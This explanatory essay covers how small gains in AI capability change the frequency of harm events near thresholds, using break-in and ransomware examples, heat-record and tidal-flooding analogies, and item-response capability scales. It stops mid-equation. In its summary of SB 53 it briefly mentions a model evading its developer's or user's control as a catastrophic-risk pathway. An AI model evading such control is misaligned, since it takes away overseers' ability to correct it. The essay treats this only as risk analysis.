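# How gradual gains in AI capability change the frequency of harm events near a safety threshold

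## Harm thresholds, event rates and baselines

AI models can change how often harmful events happen by making attempts at harm cheaper, easier or more likely to work. Researchers who estimate the size of that change borrow much of their vocabulary from epidemiologists and from engineers who study floods and earthquakes. To illustrate the main terms, suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the networks of small companies, and that 5% succeed, which comes to 50 break-ins a year. If the criminals then start using a new AI model that raises the success rate to 6%, the same 1,000 attempts lead to 60 break-ins a year.

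Each break-in is a *harm event*, an occurrence whose outcome reaches or passes a stated level of harm, called the *harm threshold*. The threshold here is simple because an attacker either gets into the network or doesn't. The *exceedance probability* is the chance that one outcome reaches or passes the harm threshold (5% before the model, 6% after), and the *event rate* is the expected number of harm events in a period (50 a year before, 60 after). The *baseline* is the level of risk from which the increase is measured, here the level just before the model came out. *Marginal risk* is the risk with the model minus the risk at the baseline, which is ten break-ins a year.

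"Expected" here means the average over many years like this one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, an event rate of 50 a year will produce between 43 and 57 break-ins in about two years out of three, even if the criminals and their tools stay the same. For rare events, the rate is below one. A rate of 0.05 a year means one event every twenty years on average, and roughly a 39% chance of at least one in any given decade.

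The event rate also depends on the harm threshold. If only five of the 50 break-ins cost the victim more than a million dollars, the same attacks give an event rate of 50 a year when the threshold is "an intruder got in" and five a year when it is "an intruder caused a loss above a million dollars".

### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

In AI policy, "threshold" can refer to what happens in the world or to what a model can do, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

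California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets a harm threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than one billion dollars in property losses. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

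OpenAI uses two harm thresholds. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or one billion dollars in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost five billion dollars and killed nobody would therefore pass the second threshold but fall far short of the first.

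A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and describes them as levels at which, without mitigation, models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model also during development.

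In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to meet the upper level, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The criterion concerns what Astra can do with the right tools and access, so a model can meet it before anyone has suffered a loss. The wording of these levels may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August.

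People care about harm, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't count deaths that haven't happened yet. It can test the model's abilities instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could use a limit on risk to decide how much ability is too much. The developer would start with a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a given severity of harm may become. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. The developer would then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the capability threshold,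 the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. From then on, the developer mostly tests for that ability and doesn't have to estimate the harm afresh for every release.

SB 53 links capability thresholds to harm more loosely. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law sets numbers for the severity of harm, but its only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", and it leaves the capability thresholds to the developers. Two developers could therefore comply in good faith and set their thresholds at quite different event rates.

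A test score is a proxy for an ability, and the ability is a proxy for a risk. OpenAI says its evaluations measure performance on tests, and it sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a new level. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even more distant proxy. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with Koessler and colleagues' view that compute should serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

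Ability is an imperfect proxy for an event rate because the rate also depends on many other factors. Koessler and colleagues mention the number of malicious actors, their skill and willingness, and how well prepared society is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add the terms of release, because the same model will tend to cause more harm if anyone can download and modify it than if its developer vets each user. They also point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, whereas OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so one model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

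Koessler and colleagues still recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable and because a strict limit on estimated risk would tempt companies to produce low estimates. This seems right as practical advice, but knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold isn't enough to predict how many more harm events will occur.

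### Attempts, probability and harm

The arithmetic that does give a number of events starts from the two quantities in the break-in case, and a third turns events into harm:

event rate = attempts × probability of success

expected harm = event rate × harm per event

If the average break-in costs its victim $200,000, expected harm is 50 × $200,000, or $10 million a year, at the baseline and $12 million with the model. Anterola and colleagues use this decomposition for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They calculate the product for each pathway to harm, subtract its baseline value, and add up the differences. Their inputs are mostly their own illustrative assumptions, so the structure of the calculation is more useful here than the dollar totals.

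A model can affect any of the factors, and small gains multiply. Suppose a new model raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,200, the probability of success from 5% to 6%, and the average cost per event from $200,000 to $220,000. No factor grows by more than a fifth, but the event rate rises from 50 to 72 and expected harm rises by 58%, from $10 million to about $15.8 million.

The harms that OpenAI pairs with its capability thresholds involve different risk factors. At the High level in biology, the company is concerned about an increased "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with known agents, which means a higher event rate. At the High level in cybersecurity, it is concerned largely about the volume of existing kinds of attack, which means the number of attempts. At the Critical level in biology, it is concerned about a new agent that could kill millions, so the harm per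 event matters most.

The rate of events above a threshold can also be a poor guide to expected harm. Ten thousand break-ins in a year at $100,000 each cause a billion dollars of harm, but none passes SB 53's harm threshold, which applies to a single incident. A two-billion-dollar incident that happens once a century does pass it, but adds only $20 million a year to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues note this mismatch when they compare their annual totals with SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. An estimate of AI harm can be compared directly with a legal threshold only if both are per incident or both are per year.

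### Risk ratio, absolute increase and odds

Two common measures describe the rise from 5% to 6%. The *risk ratio* is the new probability divided by the old one, which is 6/5, or 1.2. The *absolute increase* is the new probability minus the old one, which is one percentage point. The same definitions work for event rates. With 1,000 attempts a year, break-ins rise from 50 to 60 a year, so the ratio is again 1.2 and the absolute increase is ten break-ins a year.

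A risk ratio alone does not determine the number of additional events. If the baseline probability had been 5 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.2 would have raised it to 6 in 100,000, and 1,000 attempts a year would then produce one additional event per century. Nor does an absolute increase alone show how large the change is relative to the baseline. Ten more break-ins a year would triple a baseline of five but raise a baseline of 5,000 by only 0.2%.

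Probabilities are also awkward to add to, because they can't exceed 100%. A model can raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points from 20% or 50%, but not from 80%. Statisticians avoid this problem by using *odds*, which are p/(1−p) for a probability p, and *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. When a probability rises from 20% to 50%, it grows two and a half times, but the odds quadruple, from 0.25 (one success for every four failures) to 1 (as many successes as failures). The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0.

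Log-odds have no upper limit, so the same amount can be added repeatedly. Adding another 1.39 quadruples the odds again, to 4, which is a probability of 80%. A third step raises the odds to 16 and the probability to about 94%. These three equal steps in log-odds raise the probability by 30, 30 and 14 percentage points. At low probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal (the odds for 5% are 0.053), so a given percentage increase in the odds is almost the same percentage increase in the probability.

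### Thresholds near typical levels

A harm threshold lies *near typical levels* when a good share of attempts end just short of it or just past it. Other thresholds lie far out in the tail, where outcomes rarely fall.

Reported cybercrime gives an idea of how far harm thresholds can be from typical losses. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite as a lower bound on the true total. The average was about $19,000 per complaint. Many of those cases would probably fall close to a harm threshold of a few thousand dollars, on either side of it. SB 53's threshold of a billion dollars is around 50,000 times the average.

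A threshold can also start in the tail and end up near typical levels without anyone moving it. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got through 1.7 steps on average and never finished in ten tries, though it had a smaller computing budget than the later models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and also never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, averaged 22 and finished twice in ten tries. Step 32 stayed where it was, and typical results moved towards it. (The simulation gives every model the same way into the network, so these are not success rates against real companies.)

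The break-in case raises several harder questions. If a model makes every outcome slightly worse, how many more outcomes cross a fixed line, and how does that number depend on the distance between the line and the typical outcome? The case assumed that the success rate rose from 5% to 6%, but a developer measures a gain in a test score. How does that gain affect the chance of success on a real task, and what happens when the harm requires a long series of tasks to go right? Would criminals still make 1,000 attempts if attempts became cheaper, and would they be the same criminals? Should the baseline be a world without AI or one that already contains last year's models? How would anyone know that the baseline success rate is 5% when records are few and attackers keep changing their methods? When a model's test results are close to a capability threshold, how can its developer tell whether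 the model has crossed it? Since defenders also get better tools, what event rate should anyone forecast for next year?

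## How a shift in the average changes the chance of crossing a fixed line

When a model makes every outcome slightly worse, the new harm events are the outcomes that would otherwise have stopped just short of the harm threshold. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, locking companies' files and demanding payment. The resulting outages last 40 hours on average and follow a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve) with a standard deviation of 8 hours, so about two-thirds last between 32 and 48 hours. The criminals then start using an AI model that makes every outage two hours longer.

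The model adds two hours to every attack, so the new harm events are the outages that would otherwise have fallen short of the threshold by two hours or less. If the threshold is 40 hours, about 99 outages a year are in that range, between 38 and 40 hours. If it is 64 hours, fewer than two a year are, between 62 and 64 hours.

### The effect of a small shift

To state this generally, let m be the mean outcome, s the standard deviation and u the harm threshold. F(z) is the share of outcomes that lie less than z standard deviations above the mean. Then

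exceedance probability = 1 − F((u − m)/s)

If the mean rises by d while the spread and shape of the distribution stay the same, the exceedance probability becomes 1 − F((u − m − d)/s). For a small shift, the absolute increase is roughly

absolute increase ≈ d × density at u

The density is the share of outcomes that fall within each unit of the scale, here each hour. Near the 40-hour mark, about 5% of outages end in each hour, so a two-hour shift should add about 10 percentage points to the chance of crossing it (the exact figure is 9.9).

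The risk ratio compares the outcomes that newly cross the line with those already past it:

risk ratio ≈ 1 + (d × density at u) / (exceedance probability)

The shift adds 99 events to the existing 500 at a threshold of 40 hours, and 1.6 to the existing 1.35 at 64 hours. Both numbers are much smaller at 64 hours, but the number of existing events falls by a larger factor, so the ratio of new to existing events is higher. The table gives the results for four thresholds. The two-hour shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the same percentages hold for any normal distribution that shifts by that fraction.

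| Harm threshold | Standard deviations above the mean | Chance before | Chance after | Absolute increase (percentage points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0 | 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 48 hours | 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 56 hours | 2 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 64 hours | 3 | 0.135% | 0.298% | 0.16 | 2.2 |

The absolute increase is largest when the threshold is near typical outcomes, while the risk ratio is largest when the threshold is far above them. Someone can therefore truthfully make the AI model sound dangerous by saying that it more than doubled the rate of the worst outages, or harmless by saying that it added fewer than two of them a year. Which row matters most depends on how bad each event is. The two rows add the same amount of harm only if an event past the 64-hour line does about 60 times as much harm as one past the 40-hour line.

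### Larger shifts and saturation

The density formula works well at 40 hours but is less accurate further out. At 56 hours it gives an increase of 1.35 percentage points when the true figure is 1.73, and at 64 hours it is about a third too low. It falls short because the density at the line rises during the shift. As the curve moves up, a denser part of it reaches the line, so the second hour of the shift pushes more outages across than the first.

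The formula does not work for large shifts. Suppose the threshold is 56 hours and each new AI model lengthens the average outage by 8 hours, from 40 to 48, 56, 64 and 72. The number of harm events per 1,000 attacks rises from 23 to 159, 500, 841 and 977. The formula, applied at the starting point, would predict about 54 more events with each model, reaching only 239 with the last one.

Extrapolating the ratio is no better. The first model multiplies the event rate by seven, and another sevenfold increase would mean over 1,100 harm events from 1,000 attacks. The actual ratios for the four models are 7.0, 3.1, 1.7 and 1.2. The absolute increases rise and then fall, and are largest as the average outage moves from 48 to 64 hours, crossing the threshold. After that, the event rate levels off because nearly every attack already causes a harm event, and the number of events can grow much further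 only if the number of attacks does.

Forecasters can therefore infer little from a slow start about what comes next. Someone who had seen only the early part of the first shift could reasonably conclude that longer outages hardly affect the event rate, but would turn out to be wrong within one or two more models.

### Other shapes of tail

The risk ratio in the last row of the table depends heavily on the normal distribution, whose tail thins out very fast. Many kinds of harm have tails that thin out more slowly.

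In an exponential tail, each one-unit increase in a threshold cuts the chance of exceeding it by the same proportion. The probability of exceeding a threshold u is e^(−u/k), where k sets how fast the tail falls. If every outcome rises by d, this probability becomes e^(−(u−d)/k), which is e^(d/k) times as large. That factor doesn't depend on u, so the shift raises the rate of moderately bad and extremely bad events by the same percentage.

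In a power-law tail, the chance of exceeding a threshold u is proportional to u^(−a), where a is fixed. With a = 2, doubling the threshold cuts the chance to a quarter. Adding d to every outcome multiplies the chance by (1 − d/u)^(−a), which approaches 1 as u grows. Suppose every successful attack causes a loss of at least $100,000 and losses follow this law with a = 2. Adding $25,000 to every loss raises the chance of passing $316,000 from 10% to 11.8%, but the chance of passing $1 million rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

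The next table gives the risk ratio for thresholds that start with the same small chance of being crossed. The shift is a quarter of a standard deviation for the normal and exponential distributions. This power law has no finite standard deviation, so its shift is a quarter of the smallest possible loss, as in the example.

| Chance before the shift | Normal | Exponential | Power law (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
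| 10% | 1.51 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 1% | 1.89 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

So small shifts have their largest proportional effect on the rarest events when the tail is thin, but not when it is heavy. In a fourth case, outcomes have an upper limit. If the threshold lies just above that limit, the baseline probability is zero, and a small shift can make it possible to cross the threshold, which makes the risk ratio infinite. Flood researchers describe all these cases with a single number, the shape parameter. In the convention of *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015), it is zero for the Gumbel distribution (whose tail is close to exponential), positive for heavier tails and negative for distributions with an upper limit.

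With a power-law tail, a small shift hardly affects the rate of catastrophes if AI adds a fixed amount to each loss. But if AI raises every loss by 25%, then with a = 2 the chance of passing any high threshold goes up by 56%. Percentage increases seem at least as plausible as fixed ones for financial losses, because an attacker who can reach more of a company's machines will generally do more damage at a large company than at a small one. Estimating how a gain in ability changes the rate of billion-dollar incidents therefore requires knowing both the shape of the tail and whether the gain adds to losses or multiplies them.

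### Changes in the spread

A percentage increase raises the average and also spreads the outcomes further apart. The spread can also change by itself. If the average outage stays at 40 hours but the standard deviation grows from 8 hours to 10, the share of outages longer than 40 hours doesn't change. The share longer than 64 hours rises about sixfold, from 0.135% to 0.82%. Adding the same two hours to the mean only roughly doubled it.

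Adding a small amount d to the mean m raises the probability of exceeding the threshold u by about d × the density at u. Adding d to the standard deviation s raises it by about that amount multiplied by (u − m)/s, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold. The change in spread therefore has the larger effect when the threshold is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and at three standard deviations it initially has three times the effect. *Extreme events in a changing climate* (Katz and Brown, 1992) presents this result in the context of weather. *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (Meehl, Karl and colleagues, 2000) restates it with the condition that the event must lie more than one standard deviation from the mean.

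A narrower spread can also outweigh a higher mean, making the worst attacks rarer even though the average attack is worse. If the average outage lengthens by two hours while the standard deviation shrinks by a tenth, the share of outages above 64 hours falls slightly, from 0.135% to 0.112%.

### Heat records

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and unlike AI researchers, they have long daily records of a quantity whose average has slowly risen. Mearns, Katz and Schneider made an early calculation in *Extreme high temperature events* (1984) because they were concerned about the effect of heat on corn in the American Midwest. They described daily temperatures with three statistics: the mean, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly one day's temperature resembles the previous day's. They then raised the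 mean and calculated the chance of five days in a row with highs of at least 95°F (35°C). In Des Moines, Iowa, an increase of 3°F made such a run about three times as likely.

Part of this large effect comes from requiring five hot days in a row. If the days were independent, a 25% rise in the chance of each hot day would triple the chance of five together. In reality hot days cluster, so the relationship is weaker. The tripling also depends on keeping the variance and autocorrelation constant. When Mearns and colleagues let either change along with the mean, the probability of a run varied widely.

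It can be realistic to assume that only the mean changes. In *Extreme climatic events and their evolution under changing climatic conditions*, Beniston and Stephenson (2004) examined daily temperatures since 1901 at two places in Switzerland. In Basel, the hottest tenth of summer days exceed roughly 30°C. They found that this top-tenth level rose and fell with the summer average, while the variance and asymmetry of the distribution were essentially unrelated to the average, so to a good approximation the whole distribution shifted together.

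The match was poorer at Saentis, a mountain station at 2,500 metres. Over the twentieth century, the temperature marking the coolest tenth of summer days rose by 1.1°C, the median by 1.7°C, and the temperature marking the hottest tenth by 2.2°C. Shifting the whole distribution by the median's rise would have underestimated the increase in very hot days.

Individual years can depart from the pattern even when the long-run relationship is strong. Basel's summer of 2003 had the highest average maximum temperature on record, about 1°C above the previous high in 1947. But it had 41 days above 30°C, fewer than the 49 in 1947.

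### Tidal flooding

Tidal flooding is a better match for a harm threshold near typical levels. Coastal towns flood when the sea reaches a particular level and starts to cover low roads or back up through storm drains. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sets three flood levels for each tide gauge. According to Climate Central's *8 in 10 U.S. Coastal Flood Days Are Due to Climate Change* (2026), minor flooding begins at roughly 1.8 feet (55 cm) above average high tide, moderate flooding at 2.8 feet and major flooding at 3.9 feet. The tide comes close to the minor flooding level many times a year, and sea-level rise brings it closer.

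The density formula predicts that the annual number of floods should rise at an accelerating rate as ordinary high tides approach the line, because each centimetre of rise brings a denser part of the distribution up to it. Sweet and Park (2014), in *From the extreme to the mean*, examined half a century of US tide records and found this acceleration along the East and Gulf Coasts where the line for minor flooding was less than half a metre above high tide. They attributed it mainly to the tides moving up towards the line. On the West Coast, the increase was linear, with sharp jumps during El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that raises sea levels there. Wheeling (2015), in *Tipping point for nuisance coastal flooding may come by 2050*, reported that, overall, minor floods had become five to ten times as likely as they were 50 years earlier.

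More recent counts continue the trend. Climate Central counted the days when water at 71 gauges reached NOAA's levels for minor flooding, keeping those levels fixed over time. The average rose from four days a year in the 2000s to 14 in 2020–2025. At the 34 gauges with data back to 1950, the current rate is 17 times that of the 1950s, so the ratio depends heavily on the reference period.

Climate Central also estimated how much of the sea-level rise at each gauge was due to human activity, subtracted that amount from the water-level record and counted the flood days again. Of the 9,184 flood days between 2016 and 2025, 7,375 no longer counted as floods. On those days, about four-fifths of the total, the water had exceeded the flood threshold by less than the amount that people had added to the sea level. They correspond to the outages that would have lasted between 38 and 40 hours. The calculation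 again assumes that only the mean has moved, because it assumes that climate change isn't causing long-term changes in storms or in El Niño.

*Implications of Variability and Trends in Coastal Extreme Water Levels* (Sweet, Genz and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct support for that assumption. It fits a statistical model to the highest water level of each month at 168 gauges along US and Pacific coasts. Between 1990 and 2020, these levels rose 1.02 times as much as mean sea level, with an R² of 0.98 across gauges (1 is a perfect fit). The model holds the spread and shape constant, so it can't measure changes in either. But if the spread had grown or shrunk a lot, the monthly maxima would probably have risen noticeably faster or slower than the mean.

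### Rarer floods

Most of the evidence on thresholds further from the average comes from projections. In *Sea-level rise exponentially increases coastal flood frequency*, Taherkhani, Vitousek and colleagues (2020) used hourly records from 202 US tide gauges to study the 50-year water level, which the sea has a 2% chance of passing in any year. They added different amounts of sea-level rise to each record and calculated the chance that the water would then pass today's 50-year level.

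Taherkhani and colleagues found that the odds of extreme flooding roughly double with each fixed amount of sea-level rise, as they would with an exponential tail. In places where extreme water levels lie close together, a rise of 1 to 10 cm is enough to double them. In Honolulu, the 50-year water level is only 11 cm above the level the sea reaches about once a year, so that much sea-level rise would turn a once-in-50-years flood into an annual one. Under a high-emissions scenario, the same change would happen at about 70% of the tide gauges before 2050. Taherkhani and colleagues calculated these numbers by shifting the old records, so the results illustrate the effects of a shift but aren't evidence that nothing else will change.

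The effect of a shift depends on its size relative to the local spread. A sea-level rise of eleven centimetres would change flood frequency much less in a place with violent storm surges, where the 50-year flood may be half a metre higher than the annual one. *Doubling of coastal flooding frequency within decades due to sea-level rise* (Vitousek, Barnard and colleagues, 2017) found that, worldwide, flood frequency will increase most where water levels vary little and the tail is short, mainly in the tropics. In projections by Buchanan, Oppenheimer and Kopp, reported by Princeton University (2017), a 500-year flood would happen six times as often in Charleston, South Carolina, but 273 times as often in Seattle.

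In Taherkhani and colleagues' sample, 82% of the gauges have a negative shape parameter, meaning a tail with an upper limit. This makes large risk ratios more likely for American coastal floods. The Seattle figure would therefore badly overstate the effect of a small shift on the frequency of rare events with a power-law tail.

### Variation from year to year

The mean can also shift for reasons unrelated to the trend. Sweet and colleagues found that tidal cycles and climate patterns such as El Niño move the whole distribution of high-water levels up or down from year to year. In some regions these shifts span more than 15 cm, as much as sea level has risen in the last 30 years.

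Flood counts follow these movements. NOAA's *2024 2025 Annual High Tide Flooding Outlook* (2025) reports that 34 gauges matched or broke their flood-day records in the El Niño year of 2023–24, up from eight the year before. With El Niño returning, NOAA's *Annual High Tide Flooding Outlook* for May 2026 to April 2027 predicts 7 to 12 flood days at the median gauge nationally. That would be a record, and about seven days more than in 2000. For 2050, NOAA projects a national average of 55 to 85 days a year.

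NOAA's predictions for single years are much less reliable than the trend. In 2025–26, the number of flood days fell within NOAA's predicted range at only 42% of gauges. The north-eastern states had a median of two flood days against a prediction of 6 to 12, and one gauge in Guam had 77 against a prediction of 4 to 11. NOAA knows where the lines are, measures the water every hour and has decades of data. A forecaster of AI harm has none of these, and shouldn't expect to learn much about the underlying rate from one quiet or terrible year.

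### Differences between tides and AI

Attackers and defenders respond to each other, unlike tides, which aren't affected by flood defenses. Even for floods, *Coastal flood implications of 1.5 °C, 2.0 °C, and 2.5 °C temperature stabilization targets* (2017) warns against reading its risk ratios as forecasts of flood frequency, because nobody knows how much coastal protection there will be. A company that improves its backups after a bad year moves its own threshold. Adaptation can also cancel out an improvement. Meehl and colleagues give the example of farmers who plant their crops earlier when frosts become rarer and end up with the same risk of frost damage as before. Similarly, a company whose security tools get better might connect more of its systems to the internet.

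The number of incidents that cross a threshold in dollars or deaths also depends on how much property and how many people are exposed, unlike the number of times the sea rises above a fixed height. Beniston and Stephenson cite an insurer's finding that the cost of weather disasters grew mostly because more people and property were in risky places, and less because disasters became more frequent. Large AI-related losses could likewise become more common because companies depend more on computers, even if attackers became no more capable.

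The most serious difference is that a rising sea lifts every tide at a given gauge by about the same amount, while an AI model may help some attackers much more than others. This can change the spread of outage lengths as well as the average. Suppose that the model in the ransomware case has no effect on nine attacks out of ten and makes the outage from the tenth last 20 hours longer. The average outage still lengthens by two hours, but the effect on the event rate is very different, as the following table shows for 1,000 attacks a year.

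| Harm threshold | Events before | Events if every outage lasts 2 hours longer | Events if one outage in ten lasts 20 hours longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 500 | 599 | 549 |
| 64 hours | 1.35 | 3.0 | 32 |

When the help goes to a few attacks, it produces half as many new events at the near threshold and about 19 times as many at the far one. A test that reported only the average gain couldn't distinguish the two cases. A model could also bring weak attackers up to the level of ordinary ones and do little for the best. That would narrow the spread, and the rate of extreme events might hardly change. Researchers can't tell from the tide records which of these is more likely. They would have to measure how the gains vary between users and tasks.

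I would treat the smooth shift as a reasonable starting point for thresholds near typical levels, where a moderate error about the spread has a limited effect on the estimate. For thresholds three standard deviations from the average, the estimate depends so heavily on the spread and the shape of the tail that knowing the shift in the average hardly narrows it.

### Systems that tip

All the calculations above assume that a small gain in capability makes each outcome only a little worse. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a different model, in which a small change can move a system from a safe state to a catastrophic one. In this model, a control parameter, α, fluctuates at random. Perrier does not specify what α would be in practice, but suggests the computing power available for training, how far a system acts on its own, or the strength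 of attempts to break its safeguards. While α is below a critical value, the system stays in its safe state and the loss is zero. Once α passes that value, the safe state no longer exists, and the system moves to one where the loss can be very large.

The chance of passing the critical value is calculated the same way as before. If α follows a normal distribution and the critical value is three standard deviations above its mean, raising the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation increases the chance of crossing from 0.135% to 0.298%. But the new events can be much worse in Perrier's model. A company that would have had no outage might lose its systems for months, whereas a smooth shift turns a 63-hour outage into a 65-hour one.

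Perrier also tries to prove that an extremely large loss is practically as likely as crossing the critical value, but the proof has two problems. First, it assumes that the loss grows without limit as α falls towards the critical value. The most extreme losses would then occur only in a thin band just past the critical value, and this band gets thinner as the losses get larger, so their probability shrinks towards zero. Second, the paper's main example, a fold, doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its loss starts near zero at the critical value and grows from there. The chance of a crossing is still an upper limit on the chance of any loss, since there is no loss without a crossing. This version of the paper was still under peer review and contains no data, so it describes a possibility and gives no reason to think that AI systems behave this way.

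The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because a tipping system would give much less warning. In the smooth case, minor events become more frequent along with major ones and always outnumber them. After the two-hour shift, 1,000 attacks cause 227 outages longer than 48 hours, 40 longer than 56 hours and three longer than 64. If instead each crossing shut a company down for a month, the numbers of outages longer than 48, 100 and 500 hours would all be equal. Before the first crossing there would be no outages, however close α was to the critical value.

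Researchers could distinguish a smooth shift from a tipping point by looking for outcomes of intermediate severity. A smooth shift is the better description if these outcomes are common and become more frequent as capability grows, while a tipping model fits better if nearly all outcomes are either harmless or disastrous. Results on the 32-step simulated network attack look more like a smooth shift, at least in what AI models can do. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 before any model finished the attack.

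A power-law tail and a tipping point both produce long periods of small losses followed by an enormous one, so a few years of harm records could fit either model. Experiments would distinguish them sooner. A developer could vary a system's permissions or computing budget in small steps inside a test environment and check whether the damage grows in proportion or jumps at some point. The developer could then reverse the steps. If the shift was smooth, the damage should return to its earlier level, but a system that has tipped often stays in its new state after the parameter returns to its old value.

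## From a capability score to the chance of success on one task

When a model's test score goes up, a developer needs a way to convert that gain into a change in success rate, such as the rise from 5% to 6% in the break-in case. Several groups that test AI models do this with a method borrowed from school examinations.

### Item response models

Educational testers developed *item response theory* to compare students who had taken different exams. Someone who gets 60% on a hard paper may be more able than someone who gets 80% on an easy one, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together and puts both on one scale. For an AI model attempting a task, the formula is

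chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance changes as ability passes difficulty. This is the *logistic curve*, which is shaped like a stretched S. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one point below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, and a model one point above it succeeds 73% of the time. With a slope of 2, the figures are 12% and 88%.

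To estimate these numbers, researchers start with a table of each model's results on each task. A computer then adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the curve's predictions best fit the table. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so researchers can choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every task has the same slope. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, the number of tasks an AI model solves is then enough to estimate its ability, whichever tasks it solved.

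The odds of success equal e^(a(C − D)), so a gain of g points in ability multiplies the odds by e^(ag), however hard the task is. But the increase in the probability of success depends on p, the probability before the gain. For a small gain, the increase is about a × g × p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.05 when p is 5%, the same gain adds around five times as many percentage points when the model starts at 50% as when it starts at 5%.

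For tasks that are far too hard for a model, the logistic curve is nearly exponential, so a given gain in capability raises each small chance of success by almost the same percentage.

### The CAISI scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the American government, uses a scale of this kind for cyber ability. In a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the company Moonshot AI, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) define it so that 400 points mean a tenfold rise in the odds of solving tasks. A gain of 100 points therefore multiplies the odds by the fourth root of ten, about 1.78. The rest is arithmetic:

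| Chance before | After a gain of 100 points | After a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 34% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 95% | 97.1% | 99.5% |

A gain of 100 points gives a risk ratio of 1.7 when the starting chance is 5% and 1.3 when it is 50%. In the break-in case, the rise from 5% to 6% would take only about 34 points.

Someone who uses the scale this way has to check what counted as "success" in the tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The benchmark measures how far a model progresses, from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 never reached that outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. If the harm threshold is "the attacker runs code on the target", Kimi K3's observed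 success rate is zero, despite its score of 32%.

Kimi K3's position on the scale is also less certain than other models', because UK AISI / CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. They based the other models' scores on more tasks, covering more kinds of cyber work.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time skilled professionals take to complete it. It pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt each task several times. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which a fitted logistic curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish a task several times faster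 than people do.

METR (2026) sets out the equation in a March post on its modelling assumptions. Written in odds, it is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β is the slope. If the horizon doubles, the odds on any given task grow by a factor of 2^β. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and the two horizons together determine the slope. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so (50% horizon / 80% horizon)^β = 4, which gives

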